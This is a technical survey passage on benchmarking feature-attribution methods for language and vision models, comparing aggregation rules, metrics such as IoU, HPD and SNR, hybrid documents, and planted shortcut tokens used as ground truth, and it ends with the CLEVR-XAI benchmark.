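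The max also depends on sentence length. If token scores were pure noise, every token would have the same chance of being the highest in the text, so a sentence of 40 tokens would have a higher max than a sentence of 10 four times out of five. Answer sentences in QUACKIE are probably longer than average, because a long sentence has more phrases that a crowdworker can ask about. If so, taking the max of random token scores might select the answer sentence more often than QUACKIE's random baseline does, since that baseline orders whole sentences without regard to length. Rychener and colleagues do not report a score for always picking the longest sentence.

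Positive and negative scores can also cancel in the sum. If one token scores 0.6 and another −0.6, they add up to zero even though both affected the output. That may be correct if one word made "answerable" more likely and the other made it less likely by the same amount. But if the signs are mostly noise, the sum hides the tokens' real effect. The max avoids cancellation by using only the highest score in the sentence.

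Gradient methods have an earlier aggregation step in which positive and negative values can cancel. A language model represents each token as a vector of several hundred numbers, and the gradient has a value for each. Rychener and colleagues add up these values to score the token. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured how much this step matters. They gave multilingual models English sentence pairs and their translations into four other languages, and checked whether each method scored matching words similarly. They combined the values within a token by averaging them, which ranks tokens exactly as a sum would, or by taking their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), which removes the signs.

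| Method | Correlation across languages, average | Correlation across languages, L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Saliency | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Input × gradient, which multiplies each gradient value by the corresponding input value, goes from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. Saliency barely changes because Zaman and Belinkov's version takes absolute values first, so positive and negative values can't cancel.

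Zaman and Belinkov's test measures consistency across translations, not faithfulness, and a method that scored every word by its rarity would also be consistent. When they measured comprehensiveness instead, switching to the L2 norm raised the score of input × gradient only from 0.295 to 0.315. On QUACKIE, Integrated Gradients still finds the answer sentence for ALBERT in about 86% of cases when its signed values are summed. Still, reproducing a gradient result requires knowing how the signs were treated, and Rychener and colleagues don't say whether they took absolute values before summing in their Saliency baseline.

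The max also has a weakness, because one stray token can decide the ranking. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) compared six methods on a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. For three of the methods, including Integrated Gradients, about 10% of the tokens ranked in the top four were punctuation marks. The classifier is unlikely to have relied on punctuation, because both sentences ended in a full stop in nearly every example. Kamp and colleagues suggest that these methods may find roughly where the evidence is but not the exact word.

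### Rules between sum and max

A compromise is to combine only the few highest token scores. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* to find which training documents a model learned a fact from. Standard methods score a document by averaging over all its tokens. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew that the documents stating a fact were the model's only source for it.

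In one test with 50 facts and 50 documents per fact, averaging all tokens recovered 1% of the right documents, and averaging only the top ten recovered 30%. Yu and colleagues then changed the loss function from which the method computes its gradients, because the usual loss gives almost no gradient to tokens that the model predicts with confidence, and those tokens can be the ones that state the fact. With the new loss, recovery rose to 35% and 100%, respectively.

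On a second benchmark, though, keeping only the top ten tokens changed the results by at most six percentage points, sometimes for the worse. Yu and colleagues think the benefit depends on how widely the evidence is spread within a document. In their results, the same aggregation rule added 29 points with one loss and 65 with the other, so it is also hard to judge a rule separately from the method.

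*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) still scores each sentence by averaging its token attributions, a rule that Rychener and colleagues did not test. The choice of rule does not always matter. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) scores the worked examples in a language model's prompt, and the overall trend for every method was the same with the sum as with the max.

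### The three metrics

Rychener and colleagues define three metrics, one each for explanations that select, rank or score sentences. They average each metric over all examples.

IoU stands for intersection over union:

IoU = (sentences both selected and correct) / (sentences selected, correct or both)

QUACKIE has one correct sentence per text. If an explanation also selects one sentence, its IoU is 1 if that sentence is correct and 0 otherwise, so the average IoU is the share of texts in which the method ranked the correct sentence first. An explanation that selected two sentences, one of them correct, would get 0.5.

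HPD, for "highest precision for detection", gives partial credit when the answer sentence is near the top:

HPD = 1 / (rank of the answer sentence)

An answer sentence ranked third scores 1/3, because the top three sentences have to be selected to include it and only one of them is correct. The score falls by 0.5 from first to second place, but by only 0.05 from fourth to fifth. The published formula takes the minimum precision over all selections that include the answer sentence, which would always be one over the number of sentences in the text, whatever the explanation. The metric's name and its description in words both require the maximum.

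SNR, for signal-to-noise ratio, uses the scores themselves. If s is the answer sentence's score, and m and v are the mean and variance of the other sentences' scores, then

SNR = (s − m)² / v

SNR is meant to reward a method that separates the answer sentence clearly from the rest. Dividing by the variance makes the result independent of scale, so gradients and LIME coefficients can be compared. Rychener and colleagues treat SNR as secondary because it measures how selective the scores are, whereas IoU and HPD measure how well the explanation reflects what the model does. They also note that anyone could raise SNR by shrinking the differences between the low-scoring sentences after computing the explanation.

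### Results on SQuAD

This table gives IoU on SQuAD 2.0 in percent. The number after LIME or SHAP is the sampling budget, which is how many altered texts the method could send to the model for one explanation.

| Method | RoBERTa, sum | RoBERTa, max | ALBERT, sum | ALBERT, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 10 | 37.70 | 34.06 | 38.47 | 35.36 |
| LIME, 100 | 58.04 | 57.86 | 69.90 | 68.30 |
| SHAP, 10 | 30.48 | 29.69 | 32.90 | 30.81 |
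| SHAP, 100 | 54.85 | 52.45 | 65.92 | 62.34 |
| Saliency | 74.74 | 66.27 | 91.12 | 80.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 66.73 | 62.73 | 85.93 | 87.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 60.98 | 59.48 | 91.28 | 82.16 |
| Random order | 24.64 | 24.64 | 25.38 | 25.38 |

The methods rank in the same order by HPD in all four columns. With the sum, HPD ranges from 41.22 (SHAP, 10) to 79.91 (Saliency) on RoBERTa, and from 44.09 (SHAP, 10) to 93.08 (SmoothGrad) on ALBERT. The random baseline scores 40.28 and 40.71.

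On ALBERT, Saliency leads Integrated Gradients by 5.2 points with the sum but trails it by 6.3 points with the max. These gaps are about 260 and 320 of the 5,066 texts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The ranking also reverses for ALBERT on all four SQuADShifts test sets. For RoBERTa, it reverses on the New York Times and Reddit, but Saliency leads under both rules on SQuAD, the new Wikipedia articles and Amazon reviews. Reporting only one rule could therefore make either method look better, even though the attributions are the same.

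The results do not match the theoretical argument for summing scores. Summing makes the most sense for Integrated Gradients, yet on ALBERT that method does slightly better with the max. Saliency gains 8 to 10 points from summing, even though the argument is weaker for plain gradients. If each method used its better rule, Saliency would still beat Integrated Gradients on both models.

Rychener and colleagues conclude from these results that practitioners should use white-box methods when they have access to the model. Saliency's results support this on both models, but the advantage depends partly on the small number of samples, chosen because LIME's usual 5,000 altered texts would have taken too long. Going from 10 to 100 altered texts added about 20 points to LIME's IoU on RoBERTa and 31 on ALBERT. On RoBERTa, this left LIME only three points behind SmoothGrad.

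QUACKIE calls it surprising that SmoothGrad improved little on Saliency, and suggests that adding up scores within tokens and sentences already removes most of the noise. That could explain the near tie on ALBERT, but on RoBERTa SmoothGrad is almost 14 points worse. QUACKIE averaged gradients over only 5 noisy copies of each text, whereas Smilkov and colleagues saw improvements up to about 50 copies on images. RoBERTa's extreme confidence may have made this worse. The gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and p(1 − p) is close to zero when p is close to 1. One noisy copy that makes the model less certain could then outweigh the other four.

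Nearly every method scores lower on RoBERTa than on ALBERT. The explanations may be worse, but the ground truth may also be less accurate for RoBERTa, whose output stayed "answerable" in about 38% of the SQuAD texts after the answer sentence was deleted. IoU cannot distinguish these causes. The two models' scores also come from different examples.

### Why SNR misleads

SNR squares the distance between the answer sentence's score and the mean of the others, so it doesn't depend on whether the answer sentence scored higher or lower. Suppose the answer sentence scores 0 and three other sentences score 5, 5 and 6. The mean of the others is 5.33 and their variance is 0.22, so the SNR is 128 even though the answer sentence ranks last. If the answer sentence scored 6 and the others 1, 2 and 3, it would rank first, but the SNR would be only 24.

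The published SNR results hardly distinguish the gradient methods from random ordering:

| Method | RoBERTa, sum | RoBERTa, max | ALBERT, sum | ALBERT, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 100 | 39.30 | 125.98 | 40.91 | 176.07 |
| SHAP, 10 | 73.24 | 99.16 | 67.24 | 102.31 |
| SHAP, 100 | 42.27 | 107.51 | 42.09 | 137.77 |
| Saliency | 37.29 | 35.58 | 39.92 | 38.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 37.28 | 35.71 | 37.32 | 34.99 |
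| SmoothGrad | 38.13 | 37.55 | 37.22 | 36.61 |
| Random order | 37.70 | 37.70 | 37.34 | 37.34 |

On RoBERTa with the sum, random ordering has an SNR of 37.70 and Saliency 37.29, although Saliency finds the answer sentence three times as often. Increasing SHAP's budget from 10 to 100 altered texts improves its explanations, raising its IoU on RoBERTa from 30.48 to 54.85, but lowers its SNR from 73.24 to 42.27. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, reports another mismatch for GUTEK, a method that deletes whole sentences and so needs no aggregation rule. With a budget of 10, GUTEK's IoU on RoBERTa was 88.55 and LIME's was 37.70, but their SNRs were 39.48 and 39.23.

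The high values for LIME and SHAP with the max probably arise because Rychener and colleagues fitted these methods' linear models with LASSO, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to exactly zero. Under the max, a sentence scores exactly zero if at least one of its tokens scores zero and none scores higher. If most of the other sentences have this score, their variance is tiny and SNR becomes very large.

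If all the other sentences have the same score, their variance is zero and SNR is undefined. Rychener and colleagues leave such examples out of the average. This excludes an ideal explanation, which gives the answer sentence 1 and every other sentence 0. The omitted examples can also differ from method to method, so the rows may be averages over different texts.

A few texts can also dominate the average. If the answer sentence scores 2 and the other three score 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01, SNR is about 44,700. One such text would raise the average over RoBERTa's 5,597 SQuAD examples by 8 points, which is more than the whole spread among the gradient methods.

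The published random SNR also conflicts with the description of the baseline, which gives sentences evenly spaced scores in random order. With n sentences, SNR is greatest when the answer sentence has the highest or lowest score, and it then equals 3n / (n − 2). That is 9 for three sentences and 5 for five. Texts with two sentences are excluded because a single other sentence has no variance. The average therefore cannot exceed 9, but the published value is 37.70. The random HPD also conflicts with the description. If every rank is equally likely, texts with an average of 5.32 sentences should have an average HPD of at least 44%, but the published value is 40.28%. The code or the examples behind these two numbers must differ from the description. The random IoU does not conflict with it, so the main comparison is unaffected.

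### Agreement on tokens and on spans

Scoring whole sentences hides disagreements about words. Kamp and colleagues tested whether explanation methods agree more when compared on spans (short phrases such as "the dog" or "are standing"). They counted a span as selected if it contained at least one selected token, much as taking the max scores a sentence by its highest-scoring token.

Some disagreements between methods are systematic. Kamp and colleagues looked at 1,963 phrases made of a determiner and a noun, in which both plain gradients and input × gradient had selected at least one token. Plain gradients selected the noun in 99% of them. In nearly half of those cases input × gradient selected the determiner, so the two methods chose different tokens within the same phrase.

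Agreement across all pairs of methods averaged 0.61 on tokens and 0.69 on spans, where 0.5 means that two methods selected nothing in common and 1 means that they selected exactly the same parts. Of the tokens that at least one of the two methods selected, both selected about 22%. For spans, the figure was about 38%. Random selections would score 0.54 on tokens and 0.57 on spans, so agreement appears to exceed chance by more on spans (0.12) than on tokens (0.07).

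Much of that growth probably comes from the choice of baseline. The random selections assumed four tokens per example, but the methods could select more, and Integrated Gradients selected about seven on average. Kamp and colleagues also compared each method with a shuffled copy of its own scores, which controls for the number of tokens selected. These shuffled baselines average about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for spans over the six methods, and the methods' actual agreement is about 0.03 higher at both levels. Methods agree more often on spans mainly because larger units make chance agreement more likely. QUACKIE's sentences are larger still, so two methods with similar IoU may highlight quite different words.

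Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that agreement between methods could serve as a proxy for faithfulness. Integrated Gradients would score poorly by that standard, since in their study it agreed less with every other method than with a shuffled copy of itself. But on QUACKIE it found the answer sentence more often than LIME and SHAP, which agreed well with each other in that study. The tasks, models and sampling budgets differ, so this does not refute the suggestion, but it is a reason not to replace a ground truth with agreement between methods.

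They also question whether combining token scores makes sense at all, since methods prefer different kinds of words. Because the ground truth is at the sentence level, methods that score tokens have to combine their scores, but methods that alter the text can delete whole sentences instead.

### What to fix in advance

QUACKIE's software takes one number per sentence from an explanation method, so researchers who submit a method choose the aggregation rule themselves. Two rows labelled "Integrated Gradients" could therefore use different rules. Requiring the same rule for everyone would make the rows easy to compare, but the ALBERT results show that it would put some methods at a disadvantage. The evidence better supports treating the rule as part of the method and naming it in the row.

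Researchers would then have to choose the rule before seeing the test results. Anyone who tries several rules on the test data and reports the best score gains an advantage unrelated to the explanation method. For Saliency on ALBERT, the two rules differ by more than 10 points. A separate set of questions, used only for choosing settings, would prevent this advantage.

The same applies to the steps before the sentence score. A result should state how the values within a token are combined, whether signs are kept, and which model output the method explains. With averaging within tokens, Zaman and Belinkov found that the result for Integrated Gradients on their test rose from 0.19 to 0.24 when the method explained the loss instead of the score of the predicted class.

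The selection also has to be the same size for all methods. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared methods that score single tokens with methods that score pairs of tokens or pairs of spans. A token method's top-ranked item contains one token, but a span method's usually contains several, so deleting the span method's item would change the text more. Sun and colleagues therefore matched the number of distinct tokens across methods for each input. QUACKIE mostly avoids this problem because every method selects one sentence from the same list, but a benchmark that allowed several sentences would need a limit.

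Scoring also needs a rule for ties, because with LASSO and the max, several sentences can score zero, and their order then depends on how the software sorts equal values. This may be why SHAP with 10 altered texts scores higher than random ordering on RoBERTa by IoU (29.69 to 24.64) but lower by HPD (37.74 to 40.28). Giving tied sentences their average rank would remove this dependence.

The random baseline should score tokens at random and combine the scores with the same sum or max as the methods. This would show how often each rule selects the answer sentence through sentence length alone.

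## Text benchmarks that splice documents or plant a clue

QUACKIE takes its evidence from ordinary text, and RoBERTa often gave the same output after that evidence was removed. Researchers can control the evidence better by assembling the text themselves, or by planting a clue and training a model that has to use it. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) had already published two text benchmarks that needed no human annotations, in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, when Rychener and colleagues presented QUACKIE as the first benchmark with an unbiased ground truth.

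Poerner and colleagues objected that human annotation is expensive and that it shows what people attend to, which may not be what the classifier uses. In a collection of newsgroup posts, the surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times, 11 of them in the electronics group, so a classifier probably learns it as a sign of electronics. One explanation method marked the name as relevant, but the human annotator did not.

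### Hybrid documents

Poerner and colleagues split test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them in groups of ten to make hybrid documents. They used Yelp reviews, which are positive or negative, and posts from 20 newsgroups. Each word keeps the label of the document it came from. A classifier labels the hybrid, and an explanation method scores a hit if its top-scored word comes from a document with the predicted label.

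Suppose three of the ten sentences come from hockey posts and one from an electronics post. If the classifier outputs "hockey", the top word should be in one of the hockey sentences, and if it outputs "electronics", the top word should be in the electronics sentence. Because the ground truth depends on the predicted label, Poerner and colleagues had to discard only the hybrids whose predicted label matched none of their sentences. They discarded under 0.1% of the Yelp hybrids and 14 to 20% of the newsgroup ones.

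Poerner and colleagues did not check that the classifiers relied on the matching pieces. They assumed this was true on average but acknowledged exceptions, since a positive review may contain a negative sentence. If that sentence leads a classifier to output "negative", a correct attribution to it counts as a miss. They argue that such errors make the absolute scores unreliable but still allow comparisons between methods, which is reasonable when the gaps between scores are large.

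*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, from 2026, splices two segments together to make test paragraphs for models as large as Llama-3.1-70B. In one example, a woman returns to her village after a storm, the next sentence says that photosynthesis occurs mainly in the leaves, and the question is where photosynthesis takes place. A model of that size has probably memorised the answer, so it may not need the passage. Trinh and colleagues propose a protocol that would reveal this by comparing the model's accuracy with and without the passage.

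The published HETA scores also don't match the metric's description. The metric scales the attributions to sum to 1, then subtracts the attribution on the story from the attribution on the evidence. HETA's attributions are never negative, so its score cannot exceed 1, but the published values range from 4.25 to 5.10.

### Verbs and their subjects

The other benchmark from Poerner and colleagues uses subject-verb agreement. A network reads the part of a Wikipedia sentence before the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above [encourages]", the subject "link" determines the answer, so the explanation method should give it the highest score. Unlike QUACKIE, this benchmark also covers wrong predictions. If the network wrongly predicts a plural, the highest-scoring word should be a plural noun.

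The networks were recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which read a text word by word. Transformers like BERT have since largely replaced them. Earlier work had shown that an LSTM can predict the verb's number with over 99% accuracy, but this does not prove that the network uses the subject. Poerner and colleagues give the example "few if any events in history [are]", where "few" is also a good clue for the plural.

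They compared gradient methods with two that pass the output score back through the network layer by layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides each neuron's score among its inputs according to how much each contributed. DeepLIFT does the same for the difference from a baseline input. LIMSSE, their own variant of LIME, queries the model with random snippets of one to six words. The table gives the share of hits for the LSTMs.

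| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Subject of the verb | Wrong verb predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Input × gradient | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
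| Word before the verb | – | – | 0.66 | 0.25 |

The random baseline on Yelp is high because about 70% of the words in a hybrid come from reviews with the predicted label. LIMSSE does very well on hybrids, but for correct verb predictions it is no better than always choosing the word before the verb. Its snippets are too short to contain both a distant subject and the words between it and the verb.

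Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the agreement test for newer models in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, using about 29,000 samples. They applied the explanation methods to the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural verb forms, and only where the model predicted the correct form. The table shows how often one of the two top-scored tokens belonged to the subject. AttnLRP is a version of LRP that also passes scores through the calculation of the attention weights. ALTI-Logit splits the output score into contributions from the model's layers and tokens.

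| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (norm) | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Input × gradient | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

The best method depends on the model family, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. The plain gradient ties for first place on BERT but barely beats random scores on Llama.

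They also found an error in an earlier agreement benchmark, which had always used the first subject in the sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit's mean 1/rank, the same calculation as QUACKIE's HPD, was about 0.60 with the error and 0.81 with the right subjects. That increase of about 0.21 is twice the gap between ALTI-Logit and LRP, the next best method.

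Another metric in the same study counts a token as correct if it has a positive score inside the subject or a zero or negative score outside it. The gradient's norm is always positive, so this metric counts nearly every token outside the subject as an error, and the gradient scores 0.041 on BERT, compared with 0.50 for random scores. Arras and colleagues conclude that the metric's assumption about signs is unsuitable.

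*NormXLogit* (2024) uses short artificial sentences, such as one beginning "The sister of doctors", and treats "sister" as the known evidence. It calls this a "strong prior" on which token drives the prediction. That description is fair, because grammar determines the correct verb form but not how a model predicts it. Arras and colleagues suggest synthetic tasks as a complement, because they offer more control over what a model can rely on.

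### Tokens that decide the label

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted clues that occur nowhere in ordinary text. They added invented tokens to the vocabulary, here written #0 and #1, and created three types of shortcut:

- single token: #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1
- token in context: #0 or #1 gives the label only if a further special token is present
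- ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first gives the label

They made each synthetic example by copying a real text, inserting a shortcut at random positions and assigning the label the shortcut prescribed. These examples enlarged each dataset by 20%, so the model still had to learn the original task from the rest. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single special tokens into some of the real texts without changing the labels, to teach the model that one token alone does not determine the label.

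They then tested models on texts that all contained a shortcut. Models trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%, so nothing in these texts except the shortcut predicts the label. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, this protocol provides a controlled ground truth for what the model relies on.

The two checks are convincing for single-token shortcuts but weaker for two-token ones, because every text in the synthetic test set contains the complete shortcut. A model that used #0 or #1 but not the context token would also score 100%, so an explanation that found only one of the two tokens could be right. Testing the model on texts with one token missing would show whether it uses both.

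Bastings and colleagues used two overlap metrics. Precision is the share of the k shortcut tokens among the k top-scored tokens, where k is 1 or 2. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one must go to find all of them. If the two shortcut tokens rank first and twentieth, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 20. If they rank second and third, precision is still 0.5 but the rank is 3.

The table shows precision on SST2, a set of short film-review sentences.

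| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, average | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Input × gradient | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
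| Integrated Gradients, special-token baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The special token is the unknown-word token in the LSTM and the mask token in BERT. Each result comes from one trained model and one run, so small differences may be due to chance.

On the LSTM, five of the six rows are nearly perfect with the single-token shortcut, and only the harder shortcuts separate them. On those, the L2 norm of the gradient falls to about 0.5, as it would if it found only one of the two tokens each time. The LSTM may depend mostly on one token, but this is less likely because input × gradient often finds both. On BERT, the L2 norm is almost perfect, while input × gradient does badly.

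Small implementation choices matter as much as the choice of method. On BERT, averaging the gradient's values instead of taking their L2 norm lowers precision from about 0.99 to about 0.42. Bastings and colleagues use this to explain why another group, which had averaged the values, found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12 to 13% of the time. For LIME on BERT, replacing words with the mask token instead of the unknown-word token lowers precision on the context shortcut from 0.88 to 0.62.

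LIME's precision also depends on how many altered texts it samples. On IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times as long, raising that number from 100 to 1,000 increased LIME's precision on BERT's ordered pairs from 0.44 to 0.70. Raising it to 3,000 added only 0.01.

### A ceiling on accuracy without the clue

In the synthetic examples from Bastings and colleagues, the label is unrelated to the original text, so a model that ignores the planted tokens can do no better than chance. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* uses label flipping to extend this argument to labels that still have some connection with the original input.

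If researchers take 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive, and keep each label with probability r = 0.7, about 700 labels stay the same and 300 flip. A model that recognises the original sentiment perfectly then gets about 700 right, and no other use of the original text can be expected to do better. If the researchers then add a word to each review that matches its new label, and a model gets 970 right, the model must have used the added words.

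A model can beat the ceiling by luck on a small test set. If the ceiling is 50%, guessing gets at least 55 of 100 examples right about 18% of the time, but the chance of guessing at least 970 of 1,000 right is below 10⁻²⁴⁰.

The ceiling also limits the credit due to the original text. Suppose a model reaches 97% accuracy with r = 0.7 and could do so from the added word alone. Adding the word first raises accuracy from 50% to 97%, a gain of 47 points. Adding it after the original text raises accuracy from at most 70% to 97%, a gain of at least 27 points. The Shapley value averages the two gains, so the word gets at least 37 of the 47 points, or 79%. The researchers acknowledge that other ways of dividing the credit are defensible when r is above 0.5. This difficulty disappears at r = 0.5, because only the added word can raise accuracy.

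The researchers use this argument against earlier benchmarks that plant a clue. One image benchmark paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds and counted only the background as the correct explanation, because a model could classify the images using the background alone. The researchers trained a model on that dataset and found that it could also classify the images using the animals alone, so the background was not the only valid explanation.

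A model can also use the absence of a clue. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model may rely only on the top edge. The correct explanation of a negative image then marks the top edge, although there is no watermark there. The ground truth therefore has to include every place where a clue for any class could appear.

For their text experiment, the researchers gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. An LSTM with attention reached over 97% accuracy, so nearly all the attribution should fall on the articles. But the articles received only 8.6% of the attention weight, close to their 7.9% share of the words. Their average share of the weight over 11 training runs was 10.3%. The LSTM mixes information from neighbouring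 words before attention is applied, so weight on "beer" may carry information from the "the" in front of it. Even so, a reader who took the weights as an attribution would overlook the articles, the only words that predict the label.

Image explanation methods also fell short when the clue was a watermark, a blur or a similar change to photographs of birds. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in the altered regions, which covered 40% of the image. A correct explanation would have placed close to 100% there. The share of attribution is a stricter test than precision, because small amounts of noise on many pixels or words can lower the share even if the highest score is in the right place.

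### Planted clues in newer language models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a more natural clue in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They inserted one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, and trained GPT-2 to classify the sentiment. Because the reviews kept their real labels, a model could ignore the names and still do well, so the accuracy argument does not apply.

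Instead, Eshuijs and colleagues swapped the names in the test reviews. The name linked to negative reviews lowered accuracy on positive ones from 84.1% to 54.3%. The name linked to positive reviews lowered accuracy on negative ones from 69.9% to 33.4%. The average drop was 33 points, although the names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. GPT-2 clearly used the names, but it still classified more than half of the positive reviews correctly, so it used other words too.

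The scoring allows for this by testing only whether the planted name scores higher than a random name in the same review. LIME and a new method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), separated the two kinds of name better than Integrated Gradients did. The results were similar whether the researchers summed the token scores in a name or took the maximum. HTA had an advantage because Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these planted names. They warn that when a model gathers the meaning of a whole sentence at the full stop, HTA may mark the full stop as the evidence.

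Other researchers insert words into prompts, which requires no retraining. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies a test that puts random adjectives before nouns. If the model's answer changes, its new written explanation should contain the inserted adjective. If the answer stays the same, the example provides no evidence about the explanation.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) builds separate test sets for Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B, because an insertion that changes one model's answer may not affect the other's. Both papers test what models write about their own answers, but the same prompts could also test attributions. If inserting a word changes the answer, that word belongs in the ground truth, though other words may too.

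### From planted clues to natural evidence

Success on planted clues may not carry over to natural evidence. An invented token is in one place and determines the label by itself, but a review's sentiment is usually spread over many words that partly repeat one another. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested this difference on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by masking the tokens each method ranked highest. Input × gradient had a combined score of 29.15 on SQuAD 2.0, where the evidence is usually in one sentence, but only 1.69 on IMDB reviews. All the other methods the paper compared with its own also did much worse on IMDB. Part of the drop may come from the masking test, which undervalues repeated clues. In training-data attribution, Yu and colleagues found that redundant and distracting documents consistently made attribution worse.

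Results do not carry over reliably from one planted clue to another. On the LSTM, input × gradient found every single-token shortcut in IMDB reviews, but its precision on the context shortcut was 0.35. In the bird photographs, SHAP found larger watermarks more easily, but people most need help with clues they would overlook themselves.

Results also do not carry over between architectures. Poerner and colleagues found that the L2 norm of the gradient was among the worst methods on recurrent networks, while Bastings and colleagues recommended it for BERT. On Llama, a similar gradient norm identified a verb's subject only slightly more often than random scores did. The tasks differ, but a recommendation based on BERT is weak evidence about a current model.

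The objection is weaker for natural clues that resemble the planted ones. Bastings and colleagues cite sentiment classifiers that largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating, a short, ordered group of tokens such as "3 out of 10". In reviews without planted names, Eshuijs and colleagues found that HTA identified the rating "4/10" better than LIME and Integrated Gradients did, and found sentiment words about as often as LIME did.

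A failure on a planted clue is also more informative than a success. If a method misses the only word that predicts the label, there is little reason to trust it with subtler evidence. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* therefore recommends that before developers explain a real model, they train models that must use certain known features and check whether the planned explanation method finds them. If they suspected that the real model relied on ratings as a shortcut, they would plant ratings in reviews with reassigned labels and train the same architecture on those reviews.

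## CLEVR-XAI: questions about rendered scenes

Spliced texts and texts with planted clues still contain unintended clues in their ordinary language. Computer-generated images give researchers more control, because a program places every object and records which pixels it covers. Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) used such images in *CLEVR-XAI*, a benchmark in which a neural network answers questions about a scene. The steps needed to answer a question determine which pixels a correct explanation should mark. They had tested a smaller version in *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Osman, Arras and Samek, 2020).

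### From a question to a mask

The benchmark builds on CLEVR, a dataset for testing whether models can reason about images. CLEVR's generator places 3 to 10 objects on a grey surface. Each object has one of three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials (metal or rubber). The generator records every object's position and properties, and it writes each question as a short program. For "What is the small yellow sphere made of?", the program narrows the scene down to small objects, then yellow ones, then spheres, checks that exactly one is left and looks up its material.

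Running the program gives the right answer and identifies the objects that answer depends on. To find their pixels, Osman and colleagues rendered each scene a second time with the lights off and every object in its own flat colour. The pixels of the small yellow sphere form a mask, which is the ground truth for the question.

Each of the 39,761 simple questions is about the shape, colour, size or material of one object. Each of the 10,000 scenes has about four of these questions, which can be about different objects, so a method cannot succeed by always marking the most conspicuous one. Each simple question has two masks. One covers only the queried object. The other covers all objects and provides a weaker check that the attribution avoids the background.

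The 100,000 complex questions involve several steps, such as finding a purple metal ball, then the large object to its left, and naming that object's material. They have up to four masks:

- Unique: every object that the program singles out as the only match, here the ball and the large object
- Unique First-non-empty: those objects plus the last non-empty set of objects that the program produced
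- Union: every object in any intermediate result, such as everything to the left of the ball
- All Objects: every object in the scene

The second mask is useful for questions such as "Is there any other thing that has the same size as the shiny sphere?" The program singles out only the sphere, so the Unique mask contains nothing else, even though a "yes" answer depends on at least one other object. The second mask adds the objects of the same size. Some programs never single out an object, so *CLEVR-XAI* has a Unique mask for only 89,873 of the complex questions.

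### The model and the questions it answered correctly

Osman and colleagues apply explanation methods to a Relation Network, a fairly simple model. A small convolutional network turns the image into a coarse grid of features, and an LSTM encodes the question. The model processes every pair of grid cells together with the question, adds up the results and chooses one of 28 answers. In the 2020 version, it answered 93.3% of CLEVR's test questions and 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

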